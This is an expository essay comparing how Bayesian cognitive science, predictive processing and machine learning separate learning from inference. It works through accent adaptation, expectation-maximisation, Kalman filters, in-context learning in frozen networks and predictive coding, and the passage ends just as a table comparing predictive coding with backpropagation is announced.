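# The boundary between learning and inference in Bayesian and predictive-processing models

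## What Bayesian models mean by learning and by inference

Bayesian cognitive science studies minds and brains as systems that revise probabilities when evidence comes in. Predictive processing is a closely related family of theories, which hold that the brain does this by predicting its own sensory input and correcting whatever produced a bad prediction. Both treat perceiving and learning as revisions of probabilities, but they still call the first "inference" and the second "learning". Usually it is clear which word applies. For example, a child learns what dogs look like, and later infers that the shape behind the hedge is a dog.

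Large language models make it harder to choose between the terms "learning" and "inference". A model's weights, the connection strengths inside its network, are frozen after training, yet the model gets better at a task as it reads examples. For instance, it decodes a word in an invented code more reliably after seeing a few other words in that code alongside their English versions. Some researchers call this learning. Others hold that learning ended when the weights were frozen and that the model now only infers. Bayesian theory can accommodate both descriptions, so whether the two groups really disagree depends on what each means by the terms.

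### A word in an unfamiliar accent

Suppose a stranger says a word that could be "beach" or "peach". The main cue that separates the two in English is voice onset time, the gap between the moment the lips open and the moment the vocal cords start to vibrate. The gap is short for "b" and long for "p", but talkers differ, and the same gap can come from either word. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each word once the listener has heard the gap:

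$$P(\text{peach} \mid \text{gap}) = \frac{P(\text{gap} \mid \text{peach})\,P(\text{peach})}{P(\text{gap} \mid \text{peach})\,P(\text{peach}) + P(\text{gap} \mid \text{beach})\,P(\text{beach})}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior probability of "peach", its probability after the evidence. On the right, P(peach) is the prior, its probability before the evidence, and P(gap | peach) is the likelihood, the probability of such a gap if the word is "peach". *Using Rational Models to Interpret the Results of Experiments on Accent Adaptation* (Tan, Xie and Jaeger, 2021) models the recognition of speech sounds with a formula of the same form.

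The probability of each word depends heavily on the talker, as an invented example shows. A typical talker's gaps average 0 milliseconds for "b" and 60 for "p", each with a standard deviation of 15, and the two words are equally likely beforehand. A gap of 40 milliseconds then makes "peach" about 94% probable. If the stranger's gaps run 20 milliseconds longer for both sounds, the same gap makes "peach" only about 6% probable. A listener who has not adjusted to the accent will wrongly remain about 94% confident that the word is "peach".

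To do the calculation, the listener needs a generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. Here the causes are the word the stranger chose and the way the stranger talks. The word is a hidden state, an unobserved quantity that can change from moment to moment in the model. The stranger's average gaps for "b" and "p" are parameters. They are also unobserved, but the model treats them as constant across everything this person says. The model's structure is the set of variables it contains and how they depend on one another. It includes the number of sounds to choose between, here two, and the assumption that the gap depends on the talker as well as the word.

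People do revise the parameters. In *What do you expect from an unfamiliar talker?*, Kleinschmidt and Jaeger analysed data from 138 listeners, who each heard one of five synthetic accents over 222 trials and clicked on a picture of each word they heard. Listeners moved their boundary between "b" and "p" part of the way towards the one that suited the accent. On average, they moved it 80% of the way when the accent's "b" gaps averaged 10 milliseconds, which is close to a typical talker, and 49% when the gaps averaged 30. We would expect this partial movement, and less of it for odder accents, if people combine what they hear with a prior about how talkers usually sound. Kleinschmidt and Jaeger call this adjustment both "statistical inference" and "distributional learning" in a single paragraph, which is unlikely to confuse readers.

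### Three uses of "inference"

Nobody is confused, because they are using "inference" as statisticians do, for reasoning from data to anything unknown. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) defines inference in the statistical sense as moving from sample data to a generalisation. *Robust Filtering* (Chughtai, 2024), an engineering thesis on tracking hidden quantities through unreliable sensors, notes that statisticians count learning a model's parameters, or even its structure, as a sort of inference. Working out the stranger's average gaps and working out the word are both inference in this sense.

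Cognitive scientists often use "inference" more narrowly, to mean estimating hidden states with an existing generative model. In this sense, hearing the word "peach" is inference, while getting used to the speaker's accent is learning. The textbook *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* (2022) makes a similar distinction, defining inference as estimating unobserved variables and learning as finding the best numerical values for the parameters.

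Machine-learning engineers use "inference" to mean running a trained network on new input. Højer treats inference in this sense as usually equivalent to prediction.

The statistical and engineering meanings of "inference" conflict when applied to training a network. Training estimates a very large set of unknown numbers from data, so a statistician can call it inference. Engineers use the word only for what happens after training stops.

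The different senses of "inference" matter in the dispute about frozen networks because "it is only doing inference" sounds like a discovery. In the engineer's sense, the statement is true of every trained network in use, whatever the network does with its input. In the statistician's sense, it doesn't rule out learning, because estimating parameters and choosing a structure are also inference. The statement could turn out false only in the cognitive scientist's sense, where it means that the network estimates hidden states without changing the parameters of its generative model.

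### One round of expectation-maximisation

The expectation-maximisation algorithm, which Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin named in 1977, uses that narrower split. It fits a model with unobserved variables to data by alternating between a step for those variables and a step for the parameters.

Say a program has five recordings of the stranger, with gaps of 15, 25, 40, 75 and 85 milliseconds, and no record of which word was which. With labels on the recordings, the stranger's averages would be simple arithmetic. With the averages in hand, Bayes' rule would supply the labels. The program has neither, so it starts from a guess, the typical talker's averages of 0 and 60. (To keep things simple, the standard deviation stays at 15 and the two words stay equally likely.)

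The expectation step, or E step, holds the averages fixed and computes the probability that the word in each recording began with "p". The 40-millisecond recording gets 94%, as before, and the 25-millisecond one gets 21%. The maximisation step, or M step, then holds those probabilities fixed and recomputes the averages, counting each recording towards each sound in proportion to its probability. The 40-millisecond recording counts as 94% of a "p" and 6% of a "b". The new averages are about 20 milliseconds for "b" and 64 for "p". In the next E step, the 40-millisecond recording has only a 40% chance of being a "p" word, and after one more round this falls to 14% as the averages adjust to the accent.

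In textbook terms, the E step of expectation-maximisation (EM) is inference and the M step is learning. The E step returns a probability for every possibility, whereas the M step returns a single best value, but this is only a difference in how fully the algorithm treats each unknown. Neal and Hinton showed in *A View of the EM Algorithm* that both steps maximise the same function, which is related to the variational free energy used in predictive-processing models. The E step does this by changing the distribution over the unobserved variables, and the M step by changing the parameters. *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* goes further and allows either operation to be treated as a form of the other. Learning becomes Bayesian inference when the parameters are given probabilities of their own, and inference becomes a kind of learning when a program finds its approximate posterior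 by optimisation. EM makes it convenient to separate learning from inference, but it doesn't show that they are fundamentally different.

### Networks that improve without changing

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Training on a vast amount of text improves these predictions by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. After training, the weights stay fixed. The transformer's context is the text available to it on a given occasion, including any instructions and examples the user typed. An operation called attention lets the computation at each position draw on earlier positions, in proportions that depend on what those positions contain, so an example near the start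 of the context can affect the answer at the end. A new context therefore changes the network's activity but not its weights.

In-context learning usually refers to a frozen network getting better at a task as its context supplies more examples or evidence. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, defines it as a fixed network receiving some worked examples and a new query, and answering the query with no change to its weights. The interesting claim is that the network extracts a hidden rule from the examples and applies it to the query. Zhao points out that any network's output depends on its input, so that dependence alone would not deserve a special name.

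Machine-learning papers often call a network's weights "parameters" and its internal activity "hidden states", and Zhao follows this usage in writing that only the hidden states change during in-context learning. In Bayesian cognitive science, both terms refer to unknowns in a generative model, so a reader from that field could misread Zhao as showing that the network infers rather than learns. A network with frozen weights could still carry in its activity an estimate of the stranger's average gaps, which are parameters of the generative model.

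The same run through a frozen network can then be called either learning or inference. Zhao compares it to a learning procedure, with the examples as temporary training data. *Supervised structure learning* (2023) defines learning more strictly, as finding a probability distribution over a model's parameters. Ordinary training settles on one value for each weight, so by this standard it is "learning to infer" rather than learning in the full sense. It does this through amortised inference, which means training a network so that one pass through it yields an approximate posterior for any new data, and that pass would then be inference.

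### Five criteria

Researchers who separate learning from inference rely on one or more of the following.

- On the parameter-state criterion, learning updates parameters and inference updates hidden states.
- On the timescale criterion, learning is the slow update and inference the fast one.
- On the storage criterion, learning changes connection strengths and inference changes activity.
- On the hypothesis-space criterion, learning adds or alters hypotheses, while inference only reweights those already there.
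- On the retention criterion, learning leaves a change that outlasts the episode, and inference need not.

In models of the brain, several of these tend to pick out the same events. Yildiz, von Kriegstein and Kiebel (2013), in *From Birdsong to Human Speech Recognition*, built a predictive coding model that recognises spoken words, trained it on "eight" in a North England accent and then played it "eight" from a New Zealander. Recognition changed the model's activity while the sound was still playing. Adaptation to the accent changed connection strengths, which are also parameters in this model, and only after each word had ended. When the model was set to treat its sensory input as reliable, it adapted within two or three repetitions. Even so, Yildiz and colleagues describe learning and recognition as "parts of the same inference scheme". *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012) similarly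 places inference in the activity of neurons, which can jump from one pattern to another in under a second, and learning in the synapses, which change over minutes.

"Timescale" can refer to at least three things. One is how fast the cause changes in the world. The stranger's word changes every second or so, while the accent stays the same for the whole conversation. Another is how fast the system updates. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) uses this sense when it ranks perception as faster than learning and learning as faster than structure learning. It explains that programmers commonly update states after every observation, parameters after a small batch of observations and structure after a larger one, so the relative speeds depend on the batch sizes they choose. A third is how fast the computation itself runs, which matters for brains because their computations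 take time. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (2024) points out that neural activity can keep changing even while the approximate posterior it represents stays constant.

The remaining meaning of timescale is how long the change lasts, which overlaps with retention. *Perceptual adaptation to dysarthric speech is modulated by concurrent phonological processing* uses "adaptation" for fast, short-term improvement and "perceptual learning" for long-term change, but acknowledges that speech researchers have used the terms interchangeably. The two are easy to confuse because a quick change can also last, and a slow-changing cause may need only a quick update. For example, an accent can stay the same for decades, but listeners can start to improve with it within minutes, according to the studies that Tan and colleagues review. Such gains may last for months. *Speech perception as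 an active cognitive process* describes an experiment in which people trained on synthetic speech for eight days, improved from about 20% of words correct to about 70%, and performed similarly six months later without having heard the synthesiser in between.

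## Estimating a quantity that is fixed, then one that drifts

The stranger's accent counted as a parameter because the listener's model treated it as constant throughout the conversation. If the model instead allows the accent to shift a little as the stranger relaxes, the accent is a hidden state. The parameter-state criterion then classifies getting used to it as inference rather than learning, even though the calculation hardly changes.

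### One equation for both

Suppose the listener can always work out the word from the rest of the sentence, and the accent lengthens every gap by the same amount. The only unknown is then this amount, which we call the offset and measure in units of 15 milliseconds. Before the listener hears the stranger, their best estimate of the offset is 0, with a variance of 1. Each word gives a reading equal to the offset plus random noise, which also has a variance of 1. The first three readings are all 2.

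The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman described in 1960, gives the exact posterior for problems of this kind. After each reading $y_t$, it moves the estimate $m$ part of the way towards that reading:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + K_t\,(y_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad K_t = \frac{V_t}{V_t + 1}$$

The gain, $K_t$, is the fraction of the error that the filter corrects. $V_t$ is the variance of the listener's uncertainty just before the word, and the 1 beside it is the noise variance. An uncertain listener therefore moves a long way and a confident one hardly at all. Each word reduces the uncertainty, and any drift before the next word adds to it:

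$$V_{t+1} = (1 - K_t)\,V_t + q$$

Here $q$ is the drift variance, which is zero if the accent does not change. The table compares $q = 0$ with $q = 1/2$.

| Reading | Gain, no drift | Estimate, no drift | Gain, drift variance 1/2 | Estimate, drift variance 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 1/2 | 1.75 |

Without drift, the variance keeps shrinking and the gain shrinks with it. With drift, each word cuts the variance from 1 to 1/2 and the drift raises it back to 1, so the gain stays at 1/2.

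By the parameter-state criterion, the filter without drift learns a parameter and the filter with drift infers a hidden state. But the two differ only in $q$, which can take any value in between. If $q$ is 0.0001, the three estimates are 1.000, 1.333 and 1.500, the same to three decimal places as with no drift.

Without drift, the filter's gain falls towards zero and its estimate eventually settles, whereas with any drift the gain levels off above zero. For a drift variance of 0.0001 it levels off at about 0.01, so after a thousand words the filter still corrects about 1% of each error, compared with about 0.1% without drift. One could reasonably draw the line here and define learning as estimating things one could in principle become certain about, but that would classify a system by what it would do with unlimited data, and a frozen network's context always ends.

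### The same update in theories of learning

The Kalman update is a version of the delta rule, psychologists' standard equation for learning from errors. In the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, an animal hears a tone, predicts a reward, and changes the strength of the association between them by a fixed fraction of the prediction error. That fraction is the learning rate. The filter with a drift variance of 1/2 is exactly a delta rule with a learning rate of 1/2.

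Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, replaces the fixed learning rate with the Kalman gain. He calls associations that cannot drift "static parameters" and shows that a delta rule with a suitably falling learning rate converges on their maximum-likelihood values. Associations that can drift are hidden states, and he calls both cases learning.

Conditioning experiments provide some evidence about which case applies to animals. An animal that has already heard a tone many times without reward is slower to associate it with reward later. The Rescorla–Wagner model can't explain this, because the animal expected no reward and got none, so there was no error to learn from. Gershman's textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* explains the effect with a no-drift Kalman filter, in which each tone makes the animal more certain about the association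 and so lowers the gain. But the effect weakens if the animal has a break before the rewards begin. To explain that, Gershman adds drift, which makes the animal less certain during the break, so the gain recovers. If he is right, animals being conditioned are tracking a hidden state, but it would be odd to conclude that they aren't learning.

So far the drift variance has been a number that someone chose. Mathys, Daunizeau and colleagues (2011), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Individual Learning Under Uncertainty*, let the learner estimate the rate of change too. Their hierarchical Gaussian filter is a stack of hidden states in which each one controls how fast the one below it drifts. In their example, the bottom level is whether a light is on or off. Above it is the light's tendency to be on, $x_2$, which drifts from trial to trial with variance

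$$\exp(\kappa x_3 + \omega)$$

where $x_3$ is the volatility, a hidden state that drifts as well. Surprising outcomes can raise the estimate of the volatility, which makes the filter revise the tendency faster. As *TAPAS*, a paper on software for computational psychiatry, points out, the ordinary Kalman filter is a special case.

In this model, $\kappa$, $\omega$ and the size of the top level's steps still have to stay constant. Mathys and colleagues at one point match states to "perceptual inference" and parameters to "learning", much as the parameter-state criterion does. They also fix each individual's parameters for the length of an experiment, so everything their simulated individuals do during a session is inference about hidden states, even though the paper's title describes its subject as "Individual Learning". A frozen network is similar if its weights serve as the fixed constants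 and its activity carries the changing estimates.

### People who expect drifts or jumps

Hidden states can also change abruptly, as when a robot arm switches the force it applies to someone's hand. In the eLife preprint *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, Foucault, Weber and Hunt (2026) compared how people respond to abrupt change and to drift. Sixty people played an online game in which a star at the centre of a ring sent out beams. Before each beam, they placed a paddle where they expected the beam to land. For 30 players, the average direction had a 1 in 16 chance of jumping before each beam. For the other 30, it drifted in steps with a standard deviation of 15 degrees. Everyone played 15 blocks of 100 beams and knew from the instructions which kind of change to expect.

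Foucault and colleagues measured the learning rate as the distance the player moved the paddle after a beam, divided by the distance between the beam and the paddle. In the Kalman filter, the learning rate is the gain, which depends on the variances and not on the size of the latest error. For someone who expects jumps, the learning rate should also depend on the size of the error, because a very large error suggests that the direction has jumped and the old estimate is now useless.

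People generally did this. In the jumping game, learning rates rose sharply with the size of the error. In the drifting game, they stayed fairly level once errors exceeded about 10 degrees. A Bayesian model that assumed jumps fit all 30 players of the jumping game better than one that assumed drift, and the drift model was the better fit for 90% of players in the drifting game.

The reviewers for eLife questioned how much of this pattern came from Bayesian updating. Players often left the paddle alone after a near miss, which lowers the average learning rate for small errors. One reviewer suggested that even a plain delta rule might show a rising learning rate if it also left the paddle still after many near misses. That probably can't account for the whole difference between the games, because the learning rate still rose more steeply with error in the jumping game when Foucault and colleagues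 left out the trials on which the paddle stayed still. But they had not fitted the models to individual players, so the percentages show which model came closer but not how well it described any player.

In their description, the game required "learning, through inference, two latent variables", the average direction of the beams and how widely they spread around it. Both changed during play, so both were hidden states. The players may also have learned some parameters, such as how often the jumps came, since nobody told them these values. But the study's "learning rate" is the speed at which players revised a hidden state.

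### A parameter as a state that never moves

Engineers have a standard way of turning a parameter into a state, called state augmentation. Take the full accent model, in which the listener has to work out both the word, $w_t$, and the constant offset, $\theta$. Augmentation gives the offset a time index and adds a rule saying that it never moves:

$$s_t = (w_t, \theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$$

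The new model gives every sequence of sounds the same probability as the old one, so Bayes' rule returns the same posterior. Särkkä and Svensson (2023), in *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing*, write that this reformulation is always formally possible, but that estimating parameters separately is often useful in practice.

Some algorithms estimate constant states poorly. A particle filter represents the posterior by a large set of guesses. After each observation, it tends to copy the guesses that fit and drop those that don't. If the state moves, the model's randomness soon spreads the copies out again, but copies of a guess about a constant stay identical. Golightly, Heaps and colleagues (2025), in *Nested ensemble Kalman filter for static parameter inference in nonlinear state-space models*, note that the number of distinct parameter guesses falls exponentially over time. To remedy this,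 they occasionally propose new parameter values and check them against all the observations so far.

A less demanding remedy is to treat the parameter as if it drifts. *Inference in epidemiological agent-based models using ensemble-based data assimilation* (2021) describes this as a common choice, in which the parameters take a small random step each time. The filter can then also follow a parameter that really is changing, provided it changes slowly. The drawback, according to *Online Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Parameters of Partially Observed Diffusion Processes* (2016), is that the drift has its own parameters, which someone has to estimate or choose. So engineers do move quantities across the boundary between learning and inference when it helps the algorithm, but doing so usually introduces a new constant.

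### Counting the unknowns

A defender of the parameter-state criterion can reply that augmentation hides the difference between parameters and states without removing it. The number of hidden states grows with the data, while the number of parameters stays fixed. The program in the expectation-maximisation example had five recordings, so it had five unknown words and two unknown averages. With fifty recordings it would have had fifty unknown words and still two averages. Augmentation writes out fifty copies of each average, but the copies are equal by definition, so they add nothing new to find out. On this view zero drift is a special case, because with any drift at all, each word comes with a new offset to estimate, however close it is to the last.

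This seems right as a claim about generative models, but we can infer much less from it about the systems that use them. A Kalman filter stores two numbers, an estimate and a variance, whether it has processed three words or three thousand and whether or not the offset drifts. If the drift variance is 0.0001, the offset is different for each of a hundred words, but the last offset typically differs from the first by only about a tenth of the noise in a single reading.

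The count also depends on how much data the model covers. In a model of one conversation, the stranger's offset is a single unknown. Over a lifetime, a listener meets thousands of talkers, each with their own offset, so the number of offsets grows with the number of talkers, just as the number of words grows with the number of recordings. Adjusting to a new accent is therefore learning in a model of the conversation and inference in a model of the lifetime.

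The growing number of hidden states matters more if a system revises its beliefs about the past. Särkkä and Svensson point out that recomputing the posterior for the whole history takes more work with every observation, until it becomes intractable. In *Retrospective Inference as a Form of Bounded Rationality* (2020), FitzGerald, Penny and colleagues simulate a compromise, in which an agent revises its beliefs about recent states but not older ones. In their task, the correct answer was one of two options and switched with a probability of 10% per trial, and the feedback was 85% reliable. Some agents also had to learn the switching probability, which is a parameter.

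To learn how often switches happen, an agent has to keep a count of likely switches. Suppose the feedback favours the left option for ten trials and then the right. This could be a switch or a piece of bad feedback, and the next few trials will usually make clear which. An agent that never revises its guesses about earlier trials has already added its first guess to the count. An agent with a longer window of trials it can still reconsider adds its guess about each trial only when that trial is about to drop out of the window.

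In 1,000 simulated sessions of 256 trials each, agents with longer windows estimated the switching probability more accurately, which also improved their estimates of the current state. For agents that knew the switching probability from the start, looking back improved their beliefs about the past but not about the present. Better inference about past states therefore helped with the present only by improving learning. FitzGerald and colleagues call learning and inference "inextricably related" and leave it to future experiments to test whether people look back in this way.

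### Heads, heads, tails, heads

The order of the data matters if the quantity drifts, but not if it is fixed. The no-drift filter ends at 1.5 whether the three readings of the offset are 6, 0 and 0 or 0, 0 and 6. With a drift variance of 1/2, the filter ends at 0.75 for the first order and 3 for the second, because recent readings count for more.

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on the order of its items. Tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias are exchangeable. In the 1930s the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved something close to the converse. If a sequence of heads and tails could go on forever and is exchangeable, then the probability of any particular $n$ tosses with $h$ heads is

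$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^h (1-\theta)^{n-h}\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

for some prior $p(\theta)$ over a fixed bias $\theta$. Anyone whose probabilities ignore order therefore predicts exactly as if they were estimating a constant parameter, even if they have never thought of the coin as having a bias. (The theorem does need the sequence to be endless. If someone draws both balls from a bag with one red and one black, the two orders are equally likely, but no fixed bias guarantees that the draws will differ.)

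Take the tosses heads, heads, tails, heads. With a uniform prior, the posterior over the bias is proportional to $\theta^3(1-\theta)$, and its average is 2/3, which is the probability of heads on the next toss. Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability as

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2} = \frac{3+1}{4+2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

This rule uses only counts and has no parameter for the bias, yet it makes the same predictions as Bayesian inference with a uniform prior after every possible sequence. So we can't tell from the predictions alone whether a system represents a parameter.

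It is not even clear what more a system would need to do to represent a posterior. The numbers of heads and tails fix the whole posterior, so a system that stores them arguably already stores the posterior. FitzGerald and colleagues treat the running counts their agents keep as a probability distribution over the parameters. A sceptic might ask whether the system can use its counts for anything besides predicting the next toss, such as reporting that the bias has about an 8% chance of being above 0.9. The posterior implies this figure, but a device that only applies Laplace's rule never calculates it.

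The same problem comes up with frozen networks. To test whether a language model is Bayesian, researchers can check whether its predictions stay the same when the examples are reordered. A network that passes could be estimating the coin's bias or just counting heads.

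## A predictive coding network that adjusts activity and connection strengths

A Kalman filter's equations don't specify where a brain or a computer keeps the running estimate, but a predictive coding network keeps its current estimates in the activity of its units and the rest of its knowledge in the strengths of the connections between them. By the storage criterion, a change in activity is therefore inference, and a change in connection strength is learning. If activity always changes quickly and connection strengths always change slowly, the timescale criterion leads to the same classification.

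### Predictions down, errors up

In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published a model of the visual cortex in which each level of a hierarchy predicts the activity of the level below and receives only the prediction errors in return. The higher level then adjusts its activity to reduce these errors. After the model was trained on patches of natural images, some of its error units behaved like real neurons that respond to a short line but little or not at all to a longer one. Long lines are common in natural images, so the higher level predicts them well and little error remains.

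The neuroscientist Karl Friston later recast this scheme as approximate Bayesian inference. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017) set out the mathematics in *The free energy principle for action and perception*. In this version, activity encodes the current best estimates of the input's hidden causes, and connection strengths encode the parameters of the generative model. Predictive processing is a broader theory than predictive coding. Wiese and Metzinger note in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers* that predictive coding can mean just a way of compressing data, whereas predictive processing also covers action, through which an organism makes its input fit its predictions.

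### Variational free energy

Both kinds of change lower the same quantity, the variational free energy. For an observation $x$, a hidden cause $\varphi$, an approximate posterior $q(\varphi)$ and a connection strength $w$, it is

$$F = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln q(\varphi) - \ln p(x, \varphi \mid w)\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(\varphi)\,\|\,p(\varphi \mid x, w)\right] - \ln p(x \mid w)$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the approximate posterior is from the exact one. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The last term is large when the observation has a low probability under the generative model.

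Changing $q$ affects only the divergence, so lowering $F$ by changing $q$ improves the approximation. Once $q$ matches the exact posterior, a small change in $w$ that lowers $F$ also makes the observation more probable under the model. Neal and Hinton showed that both steps of expectation-maximisation raise $-F$.

To turn this formula into a network, Buckley and colleagues assume that all the noise is Gaussian and that $q$ is a narrow bell curve, so only its centre matters. Apart from constants, $F$ is then half the sum of the squared prediction errors, each divided by its variance.

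### One unit and one connection

Take the stranger's first word again, which gave a reading of 2. A network with a single unit of activity $\varphi$ and a single connection of strength $w$ predicts that the reading will be $w\varphi$. With both variances set to 1, the free energy is

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}(x - w\varphi)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\varphi^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the reading. The second penalises activity far from 0, the prior estimate.

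Let $w$ be 1 and let the activity start at 0, which makes $F$ equal to 2. The activity then moves downhill on $F$ in small steps:

$$\Delta\varphi = 0.25\,\left[w(x - w\varphi) - \varphi\right]$$

Inference is the change in activity, which goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 and eventually settles at 1, where the pull of the reading balances the pull of the prior. By then, $F$ has fallen to 1.

The connection now takes a step of its own, at a rate of 0.1:

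$$\Delta w = 0.1\,(x - w\varphi)\,\varphi = 0.1 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.1$$

This step is the learning, and it raises $w$ to 1.1. If the activity settles again, $F$ falls to a minimum of $2/(1 + w^2)$, or about 0.905, compared with 1 before the connection changed. The step uses only the error at one end of the connection and the activity at the other, which is one reason neuroscientists find such rules plausible for the brain.

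A larger $w$ means that the network treats unusual accents as more common. Given another reading of 2, it now attributes about 1.1 of it to the accent and the rest to noise, where before it attributed 1. (The narrow bell curve has a cost here. If every reading were 2, $w$ would grow without limit, whereas the full free energy, with a $q$ of adjustable width, would stop it at about 1.7.)

The activity settled at the same value as the Kalman filter's first estimate, because the network and the filter use the same generative model when $w$ is 1. The stranger's offset was a parameter in the version of that model without drift, so estimating it counts as learning under the parameter-state criterion. But the network stores the estimate in its activity, so estimating it counts as inference under the storage criterion.

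### What keeps the two updates apart

In the formula for $F$, activity $\varphi$ and connection strength $w$ multiply each other, and they differ only in that $\varphi$ has a prior and $w$ doesn't. If we gave $w$ a prior by adding $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, we could swap $\varphi$ and $w$ without changing $F$. So we can't tell from free energy alone which update is learning.

Buckley and colleagues separate them with an extra assumption, that connection strengths change so slowly that they are nearly "static" while the activity settles. Activity therefore follows the current value of $F$, but connections follow its time-integral, the total that builds up over many observations. If the readings are 2 and then 0, the activity can settle at 1 and then at 0, while a single connection strength must serve for both readings. This resembles the earlier argument that the number of hidden states grows with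 the data and the number of parameters does not, except that here the modeller builds the difference into the speed of the updates.

The gains, which set how heavily each error counts, change more slowly in this scheme than either activity or connection strengths. But Wiese and Metzinger list the idea that attention consists of adjusting these gains, and attention can shift in a fraction of a second. This ordering of speeds is therefore doubtful even within the theory.

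Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, seem to attach little weight to the distinction between inference and learning. Their mathematics covers a period short enough for the parameters to stay fixed. In the discussion, they add that parameters change slowly relative to states, and that this "anecdotally" introduces the distinction. By "anecdotally" they may only have meant "informally", since they use the same distinction without comment earlier in the paper. They do not derive it from the free energy principle, and they list how inference supports learning among the open questions.

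A footnote to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), by some of the same researchers, is more explicit. It describes parameters as states that happen to change slowly, and adds that mathematical work usually treats the two identically. *Linking fast and slow* (2023) applies this idea to brain recordings. It suggests fitting a model to each short window of data, then using the series of parameter estimates as observations for a slower model.

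Free energy also does not determine how much of an error to correct by changing the activity and how much by changing the connections. In the one-unit network, an activity of 2 and a connection of 1 predict the same reading as an activity of 1 and a connection of 2. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, found this problem in a larger model, a predictive coding version of the Kalman filter that tracked position, velocity and acceleration. The filter could learn how these states change over time and still track them accurately. When it had to learn how the states produce the observations, which $w$ represents here, its prediction error quickly fell to a minimum, but its estimates drifted far from the true states.

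### Slow activity and fast synapses

The storage and timescale criteria agree when activity changes quickly and synapses, the connections between neurons, change slowly. If this difference in speed is an assumption, we can check whether it holds in brains. Brains appear to have some slow activity and some fast synapses, and the two criteria disagree about both.

Kiebel, Daunizeau and Friston (2008), in *A Hierarchy of Time-Scales and the Brain*, simulated a bird listening to another bird's song. Two coupled systems generated the song. The fast one, with a time constant of 0.25 seconds, shaped the chirps, and the slow one, with a time constant of 2 seconds, shaped their sequence. The listener inferred the states of both systems while its connections stayed fixed. The slow system's output acted on the fast one as a "control parameter", which determined what kind of pattern the chirps could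 follow. The listener therefore used its activity to estimate something that functioned as a parameter one level down.

When Kiebel and colleagues raised the noise tenfold, the simulated two-level listener still followed most of the song, while a listener without the slow level failed completely. But when the song stopped early, the two-level listener took about 100 milliseconds to register the silence, compared with about 10 for the other.

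They propose that the human cortex has a similar hierarchy, with sensory areas following changes over milliseconds and parts of the prefrontal cortex following changes over tens of seconds or longer. Brain-imaging results support this general pattern. According to *Augmenting Human Selves Through Artificial Agents*, a review, single words lasting about a second engage sensory areas, sentences of about 8 seconds engage areas further up, and paragraphs of about 38 seconds engage a network higher still. *Estimating fMRI timescale maps* also reports shorter timescales in sensory areas than in association areas, which combine information from several senses. These findings concern how long a region integrates its input, and a region that does so over a long period might still revise its estimate quickly after a surprise. But they suggest that some activity carries information for half a minute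 or more.

Synapses can change faster than that. Place cells in the hippocampus are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. In *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, previously silent neurons acquired their preferred spot within a single lap of the track. The likely mechanism is behavioural-timescale plasticity, in which a plateau potential, a long burst of voltage inside a neuron, changes the neuron's synapses. *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis* describes experiments in which researchers triggered a plateau by injecting current into a neuron as a mouse ran on a treadmill. One plateau was enough to give the neuron a preferred spot. A second plateau moved that spot if it was triggered nearby, or added another spot if it was triggered far away.

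Some theories of working memory rely on brief synaptic changes. In 2008 Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed that temporarily strengthened synapses can hold an item in mind for about a second while the neurons stay mostly silent. If so, a synapse can store the kind of short-lived estimate that predictive coding represents with neural activity.

The table shows how three of the criteria classify these cases.

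| Change | Storage | Timescale | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity that follows a paragraph | Inference | Learning | Inference |
| A place cell's new spot after one lap | Learning | Inference | Learning |
| Synapses strengthened for a second | Learning | Inference | Inference |

A defender of the timescale criterion could say that only relative speed matters. A plateau lasts for seconds and a spike for about a millisecond, so even these synapses change slowly compared with the activity of the same neuron. Buckley and colleagues can then keep the assumption they need, at least within one circuit. But relative speed doesn't specify when inference becomes learning, and it can't distinguish the two in a system where only the activity changes.

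### Activity that settles before the connections change

So far, the one-unit network has received only an observation. To train a larger network on a task, researchers usually supply the correct output as well. They hold the input and output fixed and let the activity in between settle before changing any connection strengths. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that networks learn better when activity settles first.

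The paper compares predictive coding with backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial networks. Backpropagation works out how each connection contributed to the output error and adjusts them all, without first changing the network's activity. In the paper's example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should expect less sound next time but just as much smell.

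Suppose the network predicts the sound and smell of the river from the sight of it, through one hidden unit, and every connection has a strength of 1. Under backpropagation, only the sound has an error. Correcting it weakens both the connection from the hidden unit to the sound and the connection from the sight to the hidden unit, which the smell prediction also depends on.

In the predictive coding network, the hidden unit first settles from 1 to 2/3. At that level it predicts too little smell, and the resulting error strengthens the connection to the smell before learning can lower the expected smell. The table uses learning rates of 0.1 for backpropagation and 0.25 for predictive coding so that both lower the expected sound by about the same amount.

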